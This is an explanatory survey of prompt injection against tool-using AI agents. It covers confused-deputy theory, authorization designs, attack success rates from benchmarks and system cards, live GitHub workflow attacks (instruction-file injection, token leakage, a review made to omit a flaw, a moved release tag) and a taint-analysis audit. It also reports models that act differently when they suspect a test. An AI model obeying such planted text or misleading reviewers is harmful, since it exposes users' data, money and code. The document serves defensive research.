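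Quarkslab, a security company, built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to demonstrate this kind of confused deputy. A patient could ask for another patient's records, and the agent retrieved them because its tool accepted any patient number. When the developers added an instruction to serve only the logged-in patient, the direct request failed, but the patient could still get the records by uploading a web page with a hidden instruction. The repaired tool checks the requested number against the logged-in user or, in a shorter version, takes no number and always retrieves the user's own record. The shorter version resembles a capability, since the model can no longer use the tool to request another patient's record. This was a small demonstration on a 2024 model, Claude 3 Haiku, but the repair doesn't depend on how any model behaves.

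In the broad use of the term, a confused deputy is an agent that holds the user's legitimate authority and is steered by text from a third party. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a deputy that exercises the user's privileges for an attacker's purposes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the term to any privileged component that attacker-controlled input induces to misuse its authority. The browser agent that summarizes an article fits this broad use. Its user may read and send mail from their own account, so (user, mailbox) ∈ P and the narrow condition is false. The person who planted the text is the one without permission.

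Siu and colleagues would call that case indirect prompt injection. They give it a separate condition, which is met when an instruction from an unauthenticated source leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. Both the narrow and broad uses of "confused deputy" have precedents older than language models. The Tymshare case fits the narrow use because the user had no right to overwrite BILL. Cross-site request forgery, which exploits the rights of a legitimate user, is an example of the broad use.

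The Quarkslab repair works because the logged-in user's permissions are the ones that should limit the call. If a third party's text triggers the call, the same check passes, because the user is allowed to read the records or send the mail. A defence then needs information about what prompted the action, or a restriction on what the agent may do even for its rightful user.

The issue-sorting agent falls between the two uses. The stranger who files an issue has a GitHub account and starts the agent, much like the employee in the salary example. But the agent works for the maintainers, and it receives the stranger's text as material to sort. Comparing permissions would still be useful, because GitHub can identify the stranger and check what the account may do in the repository.

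### The "inherently confusable" argument

Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy by changing how the program selects or proves its authority. In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C sees no equivalent repair for a language model, because it processes instructions and data as a single sequence.

He therefore advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection. To estimate the impact, he suggests considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

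The "inherently confusable" argument explains why nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but not how often a given model follows them. Xu and colleagues also write that prompt injection may remain a structural weakness, but they cite his post for this, so their survey is not independent support.

His advice includes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. The rule applies equally well to the narrow and broad cases, but it can prevent an agent from doing its job. Strangers generally can't add labels to a project's issues, so an issue-sorting agent with a stranger's privileges couldn't either. Like the Tymshare compiler writing its statistics,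 the agent legitimately needs a permission that the person who started it lacks.

### Constraining authority outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic treats the model as an untrusted parser that may read anything and propose any call, while ordinary software decides whether the call runs. He distinguishes capability gating, which decides in advance which tools the agent may call, from per-call authorization, which examines each call with its actual arguments. In his payment example, an agent has a tool that changes the account receiving a merchant's payouts. Gating can only give the agent this tool or withhold it. Checking the format of the account number doesn't help, since an attacker's account number is also well formed. Per-call authorization compares the number with a list of accounts that the operator has verified.

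A planted instruction can change which account the model proposes, but it can't add that account to the list of verified accounts. This holds only if the list comes from a source the model can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, even indirectly, so an operator who asked a model to compile the list would lose the protection. The check works equally well if the model proposes a bad call because someone tampered with its training, since the check tests only the call.

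This approach is compatible with David C's argument, and he recommends such safeguards rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. Together, the approach and the argument suggest that an operator can rule out certain outcomes, whatever the model does, if someone can specify in advance which calls are legitimate. This is easier for payout accounts, because a merchant has few of them and they seldom change. It is much harder for replies to customers, because the recipient may be on every approved list and the damage may come from one sentence in the message.

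Judging a call by the source of its instruction is also difficult. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The baking temperature comes from an unauthenticated stranger, but the user asked the agent to follow it. They therefore also consider whether the action serves the user's objective. In their framework, an ideal function decides this, and real systems can only approximate it with formal rules or another language model as judge. That judge may also read text the attacker wrote, so the argument about confusability applies to it too.

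Another of their examples shows how hard such a rule is to write. A recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular stored payment method. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, even though buying ingredients serves the task. But their combined formula allows a stranger's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so its source requirement would allow the payment. The data-isolation requirement might still block it if the operator had recorded that recipe sites may not influence payments.

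External controls can therefore limit a confusable deputy to a set of permitted actions, but the attacker may still be able to choose which of those actions the deputy takes.

### From an invoice to a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request to read can end in a payment. Its hypothetical example involves an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents.

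1. A user authorizes the orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a side effect, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent, without telling it that the user authorized only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
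6. The payment service can confirm which program called it. It can't tell that text in an email led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had authorized.

The orchestrator drops the read-only limit at the fourth step, when it rewrites the task for the sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of delegation among agents, because each handover can shorten or change the context. The credential used at the fifth step is genuine, so no password or key has to be stolen. The user might be an accounts clerk who pays invoices every day, in which case the narrow definition would not apply.

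They identify three differences between such cases and the confused deputy in an operating system. One is that the agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. If the Tymshare compiler were given BILL as the output file twice, it would overwrite BILL both times, and a programmer could find the reason in its code. An agent may ignore a planted request in ten tests and follow it in the eleventh, so a successful test is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for the compiler.

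Another difference is that the authority is spread across people, operators, agents and services. At Tymshare, one operating system received every request to open a file, so its developers could add a call for selecting an authority. In the invoice example, no single program has all the information, because the email service has the message, the orchestrator has the user's request, and the payment service has the credential.

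Finally, the attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's result. The Tymshare user had to type BILL into a field meant for a file name, but an invoice has no single field to check, since any sentence in it might influence the model. This difference is less new than the others, because cross-site request forgery also arrives in content that the user merely opens.

### Chains of deputies

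In the invoice example, the unauthorized payment is itself a tool call, so a monitor that covers all the agents can at least examine it. Many downstream effects never appear as a tool call. Suppose the issue-sorting agent may post comments but has no permission to deploy software. A maintainer has set up a workflow that starts on every new comment and publishes the latest version to a production server. For that link in the chain,

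(agent, server) ∉ P and (workflow, server) ∈ P.

This is the salary condition with the agent as the employee and the workflow as the deputy. Someone who steers the agent's comment therefore gains some influence over a server that neither they nor the agent is allowed to access. That influence may be slight if the workflow always deploys the same approved code, but it is much greater if the workflow inserts the comment into a command or gives it to another language model in a prompt.

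A workflow can reasonably have more authority than the people who start it. Maintainers often want a stranger's contribution to start tests that the stranger couldn't run on the project's machines. The workflow becomes a confused deputy if the person who starts it can use it to do something the maintainers did not mean to allow.

A check on the agent's call may miss this. Suppose the check examines the tool, the repository and the full text of a comment, and approves a harmless sentence on Monday. On Tuesday a maintainer adds the deployment workflow, and the agent proposes the same sentence for the same issue. The check's inputs haven't changed, so it approves the comment again. But the call now triggers a deployment, because its effects depend on the receiving system's settings as well as on the call's arguments. Without information about those settings, the check could stop Tuesday's deployment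 only by also blocking Monday's harmless comment.

Checking a tool call's arguments limits its effects if the receiving system's response is known and fixed. For example, if a workflow only converts five approved labels into five predefined actions, restricting the label also restricts the consequences. An operator who controls both the sending and receiving systems can arrange this. The developer of a general-purpose comment tool usually can't, because the tool may post to repositories with thousands of different owners.

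Even the direct effect of an approved call can give an attacker something valuable. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for controlling what agents may do when they delegate work to each other. It also proves a limit on any monitor that judges an action by its actor, purpose, operation, data labels and destination, but ignores the content and amount of the data. If such a monitor permits messages to a destination that outsiders can read, then any secret can reach that destination through some permitted sequence of actions.

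The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows and replaces its content with the secret, leaving everything the monitor examines unchanged. The decision must be the same, so the monitor allows the secret as well. The paper's example is an agent that reviews code and knows about an unpublished security flaw. It has permission to post review comments on a public repository, and a manipulated agent can put the details of the flaw in a comment.

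This proof doesn't cover a monitor that also inspects the content, although such a monitor may make mistakes about what is secret. It would still lack information about which workflows the comment starts. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in where to put a check. A check close to the model can have information about the task, but a wrapper around a tool can't detect hidden side effects. A check at the receiving service can enforce its decision more firmly, but often has information only about the credential holder.

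### What capability discipline would have to cover

To constrain the whole chain, each system would have to act on a request with authority derived from that request, instead of with whatever permissions the system holds. Tran-Truong and colleagues define such rules for a group of agents. A user's task produces a first grant, which specifies the holder, the purpose, the permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and how many times the holder may delegate further. An agent can pass on a grant only if the new one adds nothing in any of these respects. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules.

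In one example, an agent summarizes a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to another agent. The formatting agent's grant allows it to transform the text and send it to the user. If a clause planted in the contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the transfer because the grant does not include that address.

Extending these rules beyond the agents would require changing the systems they call. The table compares four of the rules with what typically happens when an agent's comment starts a GitHub workflow.

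| Rule | Within a group of agents | When a comment starts a workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Authority can only shrink | A sub-agent gets no destination that its parent lacks | The workflow's permissions and secrets come from its own configuration, whatever the agent may do |
| Each grant records its origin | The monitor can trace an action back to the user's task | GitHub records the account that commented, but not the text that influenced the agent |
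| Cancellation reaches everyone below | Revoking a grant disables every grant derived from it | Revoking the agent's token does not stop a run that has its own token |
| Every action passes a check | Tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegation all go through the monitor | Notifications, webhooks and workflow steps do not go through the agent's monitor |

GitHub limits the authority of workflows started by pull requests from forks, but these limits don't cover workflows started by an outsider's comment.

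Taken literally, a rule that authority can only shrink would also prohibit useful deputies. The Tymshare compiler could not have written its statistics, and no workflow could label a stranger's issue. In Hardy's more flexible solution, the compiler uses its own capability to write to STAT and the caller's capability to write the caller's output. A workflow could likewise use its own permission only to apply labels from a fixed list, and use only the commenter's permissions for anything the comment requests. If a language model performs the step, both purposes enter the same context, so the software around the model has to keep the two permissions separate.

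Surapani and colleagues argue that a strict capability design eliminates confused deputies, because a component can use only the authority it has explicitly received. Rajani and colleagues' proof shows that this does not hold in general. There is also little practical experience with such designs, since Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that enforces one from the user through to the final tool. Even a framework that did so would control only the systems that accept its capabilities. A recipient's mail server, for example, could still forward a message under its own rules without requiring a capability.

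## Controlled experiments on steering agents' tool calls

Planted text leads to downstream harm only if three things happen in order. The agent attempts the call that the attacker wants, the call executes, and the executed call triggers a harmful event, such as a workflow that publishes software. If A, E and T stand for these steps, the probability of the whole chain is

Pr(A, E and T) = Pr(A) × Pr(E given A) × Pr(T given A and E).

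In an invented example, an agent tries to post a comment requested by a planted instruction in 20% of trials. Only half of these attempts succeed, because the agent's token covers only some repositories, and one posted comment in ten starts a deployment. The chance of an unwanted deployment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. When the direct effect of the tool call is the harm, as with a payment, only the first two factors apply.

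All three factors must describe the same call in the same system. Multiplying one agent's attempt rate for payments by another agent's execution rate for comments gives a meaningless number.

The attempt rate is the easiest factor to measure, because a researcher needs only a model and a record of the calls it proposes. Many published attack success rates are attempt rates, but others count actual changes to a system, so the term can mean different things in different studies.

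### Simulated tools

A stub stands in for a tool and returns a plausible answer without contacting a real system. Stubs let researchers test thousands of attacks without sending real email or spending real money.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulated benchmarks from 2024. In InjecAgent, agents built on GPT-4 complied with 24% of indirect prompt injections. ToolEmu uses a language model to generate the tools' responses, so researchers can test a tool without programming it. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated applications. Researchers can use it to compare how much a defence reduces attacks with how much it interferes with the user's task.

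These benchmarks mainly measure the first factor. A simulator can also record that a call succeeded, but that result depends on how its programmers, or the model simulating the tool, represented the real system. The 24% figure is for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

### Web agents in 2025

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) attacked four complete web agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. Their attacker could only plant content where the agent might read it, such as in a comment, forum post or advertisement. They assumed that the user would leave the agent unsupervised.

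Shapira and colleagues wrote their planted text to look like helpful guidance for the user's task, rather than an order to ignore earlier instructions. They call this a task-aligned injection. It suits open-ended requests such as "summarize the content" particularly well, because the agent plans its own steps and can treat an extra one as part of the job.

The nine kinds of attack tested included switching on the camera, leaking passwords, reading local files and posting under the user's name. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials across several language models, including on agents with built-in safety mechanisms. Because the agents could act in a browser, these rates reflect, for direct effects, both whether the agents attempted an action and whether it was carried out.

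The second factor depended heavily on how the agent was installed. The camera attack needed an agent that ran as an extension in the user's own browser, and a user who had already given a site permission to use the camera. An agent in a remote, isolated browser could follow instructions just as readily but would have no access to the user's files or saved logins. Some remote agents do keep logins that the user enters during a session, as Operator did.

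The 80% to 100% range shows that ordinary public content could reliably steer the agents of 2025. It does not measure the risk of an average browsing session, because the researchers chose the attacks and most pages contain none. Newer models also perform much better on similar tests.

### System cards for 2026 models

AI companies publish many of their prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The attack success rates are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker's budget and on what counts as a success.

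In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, attackers who could make more attempts were more likely to succeed against the model in a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt there succeeded 17.8% of the time without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without these safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards.

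If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The actual success rate was well below that, which suggests that nearly all attacks fail on some test cases, while on others an attack succeeds within a few attempts. An agent can therefore have a low average attack success rate and still be easy to steer on a few tasks.

The reported success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per scenario. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in total. The per-attempt rate is 10% regardless of which attempts succeed. The per-scenario rate, the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all ten successes occur in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has one.

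Anthropic tested its browser agent by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counting the share of attacks that succeeded. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded on the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, the per-attempt rate in a browser was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments.

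A newer model therefore has the higher rate without safeguards, even though the rates in the May card fall with each generation, starting at 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. The attacker or the environments probably changed between the two tests, so the difference between 8.0% and 31.5% does not show that the models became easier to steer.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.9% (95% Wilson interval). A real attacker could also look for a scenario that the testers did not include.

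Gray Swan, a security firm, has a more general injection benchmark covering models from several companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
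| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Single attempts to steer Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. That rate is low, but one planted comment on a popular page may reach many agents. If a million agents read it and the rate held, about 2,000 would follow it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, without production safeguards. It also warns about how the model handles malicious instructions, so the comparison with Opus 5 isn't entirely favourable.

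OpenAI's published tests are less informative about an attacker who adapts. VentureBeat reports that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has one section on injection, which covers known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services. A good score on those tests shows that the model resists attacks OpenAI had already identified. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts to make a model break its own rules, and a model that resists them may still follow instructions that a stranger has put in a web page.

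OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adaptive attacker that the company uses internally. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas. It drafts a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the text and try again several times before choosing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't get the agent's reasoning.

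In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks but gives no success rate before or after, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often such attacks worked. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

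All these rates measure how agents respond to planted text in test environments, not which workflows or mail rules a successful call would set off. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

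### Attempt rates for cheaper and flagship models

Operators often choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as sorting issues or answering customers. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a test of 27 models in which the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagships. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the forbidden call or produced a secret test string. The test software blocked any real transfer, so the rates measure only attempts.

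Rates varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98% of trials. The other nine cheaper models averaged about 47%. Some flagships also had high rates, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the action.

Mellafe Zuvic gives no paired confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and he grouped the models by his own inference about which ones companies would use at scale. He is an independent researcher working alone, and he also proposes a control for the problem. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the ratio of about 3.2 shouldn't be assumed to hold for all cheap models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

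The effect of wording has better statistical support. For some models, Mellafe Zuvic compares a crude planted order with a request for the same action that is worded to fit the agent's task. With the task-aligned request, the share of runs in which the model attempted the action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. All three increases are statistically significant. A test that uses only crude orders could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

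For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, however, task-aligned wording lowered the rate from 24% to 4% in Spanish. It raised the rate from 32% to 52% in English, but that increase could be due to chance. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that the model may have had trouble with the tool format, since he ran a compressed version that wrote its calls as plain text.

### Measuring execution separately

Researchers can study the second factor by making sure the attempt happens. Wu and colleagues did this with 20 open-source agent applications. Their software first looked for sequences of tools through which outside text could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It then revised its prompts until the agent reliably called the tools in that order, and checked for an observable effect.

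They confirmed 365 reproducible vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool. Testing each tool alone would have missed those 302.

Revising the prompts raised the share of sequences that the agents completed from 27% to over 95%. The test is therefore good for studying what happens after an agent attempts a call, but poor for estimating how often an ordinary user's request would lead to that call.

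In a simulated payment service, Mellafe Zuvic found that GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, but a check outside the model denied every attempt. The attempt rate alone would have made this system look completely insecure.

### Live attacks on GitHub workflows

Isbarov and colleagues measured attempt and execution together by running real GitHub workflows. Their test software, GitInject, runs each trial in a new repository that the researchers own.

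1. It creates the repository and adds the workflow, the project's files and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It places the attacker's text in a pull request, an issue or a file.
3. It creates the GitHub event that starts the workflow, and an agent runs on a real runner.
4. It waits for the run to finish and collects the logs.
5. It checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

Where possible, the software checks the repository itself for traces of an attack, such as a token in a public comment. Planted text can't fool this check. Some attacks try to make a code reviewer overlook a flaw, which leaves no such trace. A language model judged those reviews, and the researchers read every reported verdict.

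Researchers tested eleven named attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacker had no special access and could only submit content, for example by opening a pull request from a fork. Of the 23 applicable combinations of attack and workflow, 15 worked against at least one model. Each provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

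One group of attacks used the text of a pull request or an issue. Another used instruction files, which maintainers write to tell coding agents about a project's conventions. The workflow downloads the contributor's version of the project, including any instruction file the contributor added, and the agent's software loads that file as if the maintainers had written it. Isbarov and colleagues call this config-file injection.

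The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out an attack on the owner's costs and two tests of the Cline workflow.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
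| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed both attacks in an instruction file. The same model could refuse a command in a pull request and obey an equivalent one in an instruction file, because the agent's software gives that file more authority before the model reads it. A test that plants text only in web pages, emails or issues would miss this weakness.

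In one of these attacks, a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded that kind of flaw from the reviewer's responsibilities. Claude's review omitted the flaw, but Claude reported it when the researchers submitted the same code without the file. The attack could work without a forbidden tool call because a maintainer might rely on the favourable review.

Another attack exploited how the workflow stored its credentials. The standard step that downloads a project can leave the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a settings file on the runner. If an agent reads this file and includes its contents in a review comment, it publishes the token. Isbarov and colleagues found the weakness only by running real workflows, after the sandbox and network restrictions had blocked three simpler attacks. A one-line setting stops the step from storing the token.

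The results for issues are closer to the running example, an agent that sorts issues. Attempts to extract a token through an issue failed on all the models tested. But a Cline workflow with GPT-4o mini listed the owner's private repositories in a reply, and anyone could start that workflow by mentioning the agent in a comment. Similar attacks failed on an Anthropic workflow for sorting issues and on Google's assistant.

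The attack that runs up the repository owner's bill worked against all four providers. The attacker submits a pull request with the longest text GitHub permits and tries to get a long answer from the model. With Opus 4.7, a run cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. This side effect starts before the model decides whether to comply, so a better-behaved model reduces the bill but can't eliminate it.

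On GitHub, every attack on a given model and workflow worked either in all five runs or in none. With only five runs, the 95% Wilson interval still allows a true success rate as high as 43.4% for attacks that never worked and as low as 56.6% for those that always did. Isbarov and colleagues also tried ten rewordings of two attacks in each location, on only one model and workflow. All the rewordings in instruction files worked, and all those in pull-request text failed.

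Two Claude attacks through instruction files also worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face. Stealing a token through pull-request text worked every time on Hugging Face, but the same text failed on the other platforms. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the contributor's text from the operator's instructions, but they did not test this.

Some limits are specific to the setup. The researchers changed Google's workflow to start on `pull_request_target`, and stealing Google's API key depended on the access to secrets that this event gives. The companies may have changed their software since the researchers disclosed the attacks to them, and newer models than those in the table are now available.

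### Simulators compared with live runs

Isbarov and colleagues then checked whether the older simulators would have predicted their live results. They wrote ten tasks: six that depended on files or credentials that exist on a real runner, two that involved actions the real sandbox blocks, and two controls that a simulator should handle correctly. They combined these with five models and two user requests to get 100 cases, of which 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching live result.

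Of these 69 attack channels, as the researchers call them, 14 succeeded live and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Live successes missed | Live failures wrongly flagged as successes | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 (0%) | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 (0%) | 79.7% |

The two simulators that agreed more often with the live results detected none of the successful attacks. A program that labelled every case safe would also agree with those results 79.7% of the time, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed. AgentDojo flagged 12 cases, but only 4 were successful attacks, so two-thirds of its warnings were wrong.

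The errors come from the second factor. A model can behave identically in a simulator and a real environment and get opposite scores. When a model in a simulator tries to read the file that holds the token, the stub returns nothing because the file doesn't exist there. The simulator records a failure, although the same attempt on a real runner returns a working token. If a model tries to send data to an outside server, the stub accepts the request, while the real sandbox blocks it.

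The miss rates apply to this set of tasks, not to prompt injection in general. Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included six tasks that depend on the state of a real runner, which none of the simulators was designed to reproduce, and they say the gap is not a flaw in the benchmarks. The sample of successes is also small, so the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate is wide, from 45.4% to 88.3%. The true uncertainty may be greater, because many of the 69 cases share a task and differ only in the model or the user's request.

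### Triggers in simulations and live tests

Whether an attack is possible can depend on a rule about starting workflows. Isbarov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, including one involving a workflow that repairs failed tests. When a project's tests fail, GitHub starts this workflow, which gives the error log to an agent. A contributor could plant instructions in the error message of a new test.

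When the attack came from the repository owner's account, it worked in all five runs. The agent moved a release tag, which identifies a published version, to unreviewed code. Users who relied on that tag would have received the altered code.

The agent never ran when the attack came from an outsider's fork. The repair workflow runs the agent only if GitHub's data about the failed tests lists a pull request, and GitHub leaves that field empty when the tests came from a fork. GitHub therefore skips the job, whatever the planted text contains. Isbarov and colleagues argue that a simulator like AgentDojo would have shown a serious vulnerability, because its designers had no reason to include this rule. The researchers dropped the attack from their results because only someone who could already push code to the repository could use it.

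In this case the missing trigger comes before the agent's first call. Similar rules determine what happens after a call, such as whether a comment posted with `GITHUB_TOKEN` starts another workflow. A benchmark that replaces the comment tool with a stub can't measure these effects, because no comment is posted and GitHub sends no notifications and starts no workflows. For the invented comment with 83 downstream events, the benchmark would record only one call, and it would give the same score if the comment started a deployment.

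Developers could add the missing state to the simulators. Isbarov and colleagues accept that this would narrow the gap, and say their criticism concerns the three simulators they tested rather than simulation itself. A developer could easily correct the errors described above by putting a fake token in the right file and making the stub refuse outside connections.

Simulating downstream effects would take more work, because the developer would have to reproduce GitHub's rules for events, forks and tokens, and update them whenever GitHub changes them. The simulator would also need each repository's own workflows and webhooks, and the behaviour of any outside server that receives a notification. An organisation that tests one agent in its own system could do this, but the designers of a general benchmark don't know where people will use the agent.

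Simulation is also much faster. A live GitInject trial typically takes 60 to 120 seconds, while the offline version, which sends a reconstructed prompt directly to the model, takes less than five seconds. GitInject uses the offline version to develop an attack and a live run to confirm it.

Live testing does not automatically measure the third factor either. GitInject applies GitHub's real rules for starting workflows, but it scores only the state of the repository or the text of the review. The repositories are new and temporary, with no outside users who might install a release. When the agent moved the release tag, the researchers confirmed the tag's new position, but nobody downloaded the altered version.

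For a fixed rule, such as a workflow that starts on every new comment, the third factor is either zero or one in a given repository. The workflow file and the type of token are usually enough to determine which, without running an agent or an attack.

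## Audits of agent frameworks and automated workflows

Anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository, so researchers can check thousands of them without running an agent. Such an audit can show that a path exists from text a stranger controls to an action that needs permission, but not how often a model would follow instructions planted in that text or whether anyone has ever used the path.

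### Two patterns of workflow injection

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI. They looked for a flaw they call agentic workflow injection, in which an outsider's text enters a model's prompt and influences what the workflow does with its permissions. They assumed an attacker who could open issues, submit pull requests and write comments, but couldn't change workflow files, settings or secrets.

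The flaw has two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, the injected text reaches an agent with tools, which does the damage itself, for example by running a command. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and a later step, usually an ordinary script, uses that answer in a command. The second pattern can cause damage even if the model has no tools, because the script that acts on its answer may have write permission.

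OpenAI's issue labeller contains both patterns. One job asks the coding agent Codex for labels, and a second job applies them. The issue's text enters Codex's prompt among the maintainers' instructions, so an instruction planted in the issue could steer any tools Codex has in that job. The second job's script then acts on Codex's answer. The action that starts Codex has a setting that controls who may invoke it, but the workflow sets it to allow everyone.

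The script path looks fairly harmless here because the script reads the answer as a list of labels and only adds them. It could be more harmful if the job uses a token that lets new labels start other workflows.

### Following data through a workflow

Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI, a program that uses taint analysis, a standard technique for marking untrusted data and following it through code. It works with lists of sources, sinks and guards. Sources are values an outsider controls, such as an issue title, a comment or a branch name. Sinks are places where those values can do harm, either the prompt of an agent with tools or a command that changes something, such as one that pushes code. Guards are conditions that keep outsiders from reaching the AI step, such as a check that the sender is a collaborator.

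TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and steps. A data-flow edge from u to v means that the value of u may end up in v. TaintAWI then applies five rules.

1. Every source counts as tainted.
2. If u is tainted and data can flow from u to v, then v is tainted.
3. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, the program reports prompt-to-agent injection.
4. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of any AI step, that step's output is tainted.
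5. If tainted output reaches a command that changes something, the program reports prompt-to-script injection.

In the labeller, the issue title is a source, and its flow into Codex's prompt produces the first report. The fourth rule then marks Codex's final message as tainted. The message becomes the first job's output, then a variable in the second job, then an argument of the labelling command, where it produces the second report.

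The fourth rule is deliberately cautious, since TaintAWI treats a model's answer as something the attacker could influence even if the title had no effect on it. When Wang and colleagues switched the rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed. Four other scanners, none of which follows data past the prompt, found between 66 and 78 of them. That comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases come from its own reports.

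Finally, the program discards paths that an effective guard blocks. A warning about injection in the prompt doesn't count as an effective guard, because the model reads the warning and the attack in the same context. The program found 881 workflows with a tainted path, of which 362 had an effective guard.

These rules can miss a workflow that passes the agent only an issue's number and lets it fetch the text with a restricted command, a design Wang and colleagues recommend as safer. The prompt contains no tainted value, but the agent still reads the title and body that a stranger wrote. The design may help somewhat because it keeps that text out of the maintainers' instructions, and Isbarov and colleagues found that a model can refuse a request in one location and obey the same request in another.

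### The sample and the count

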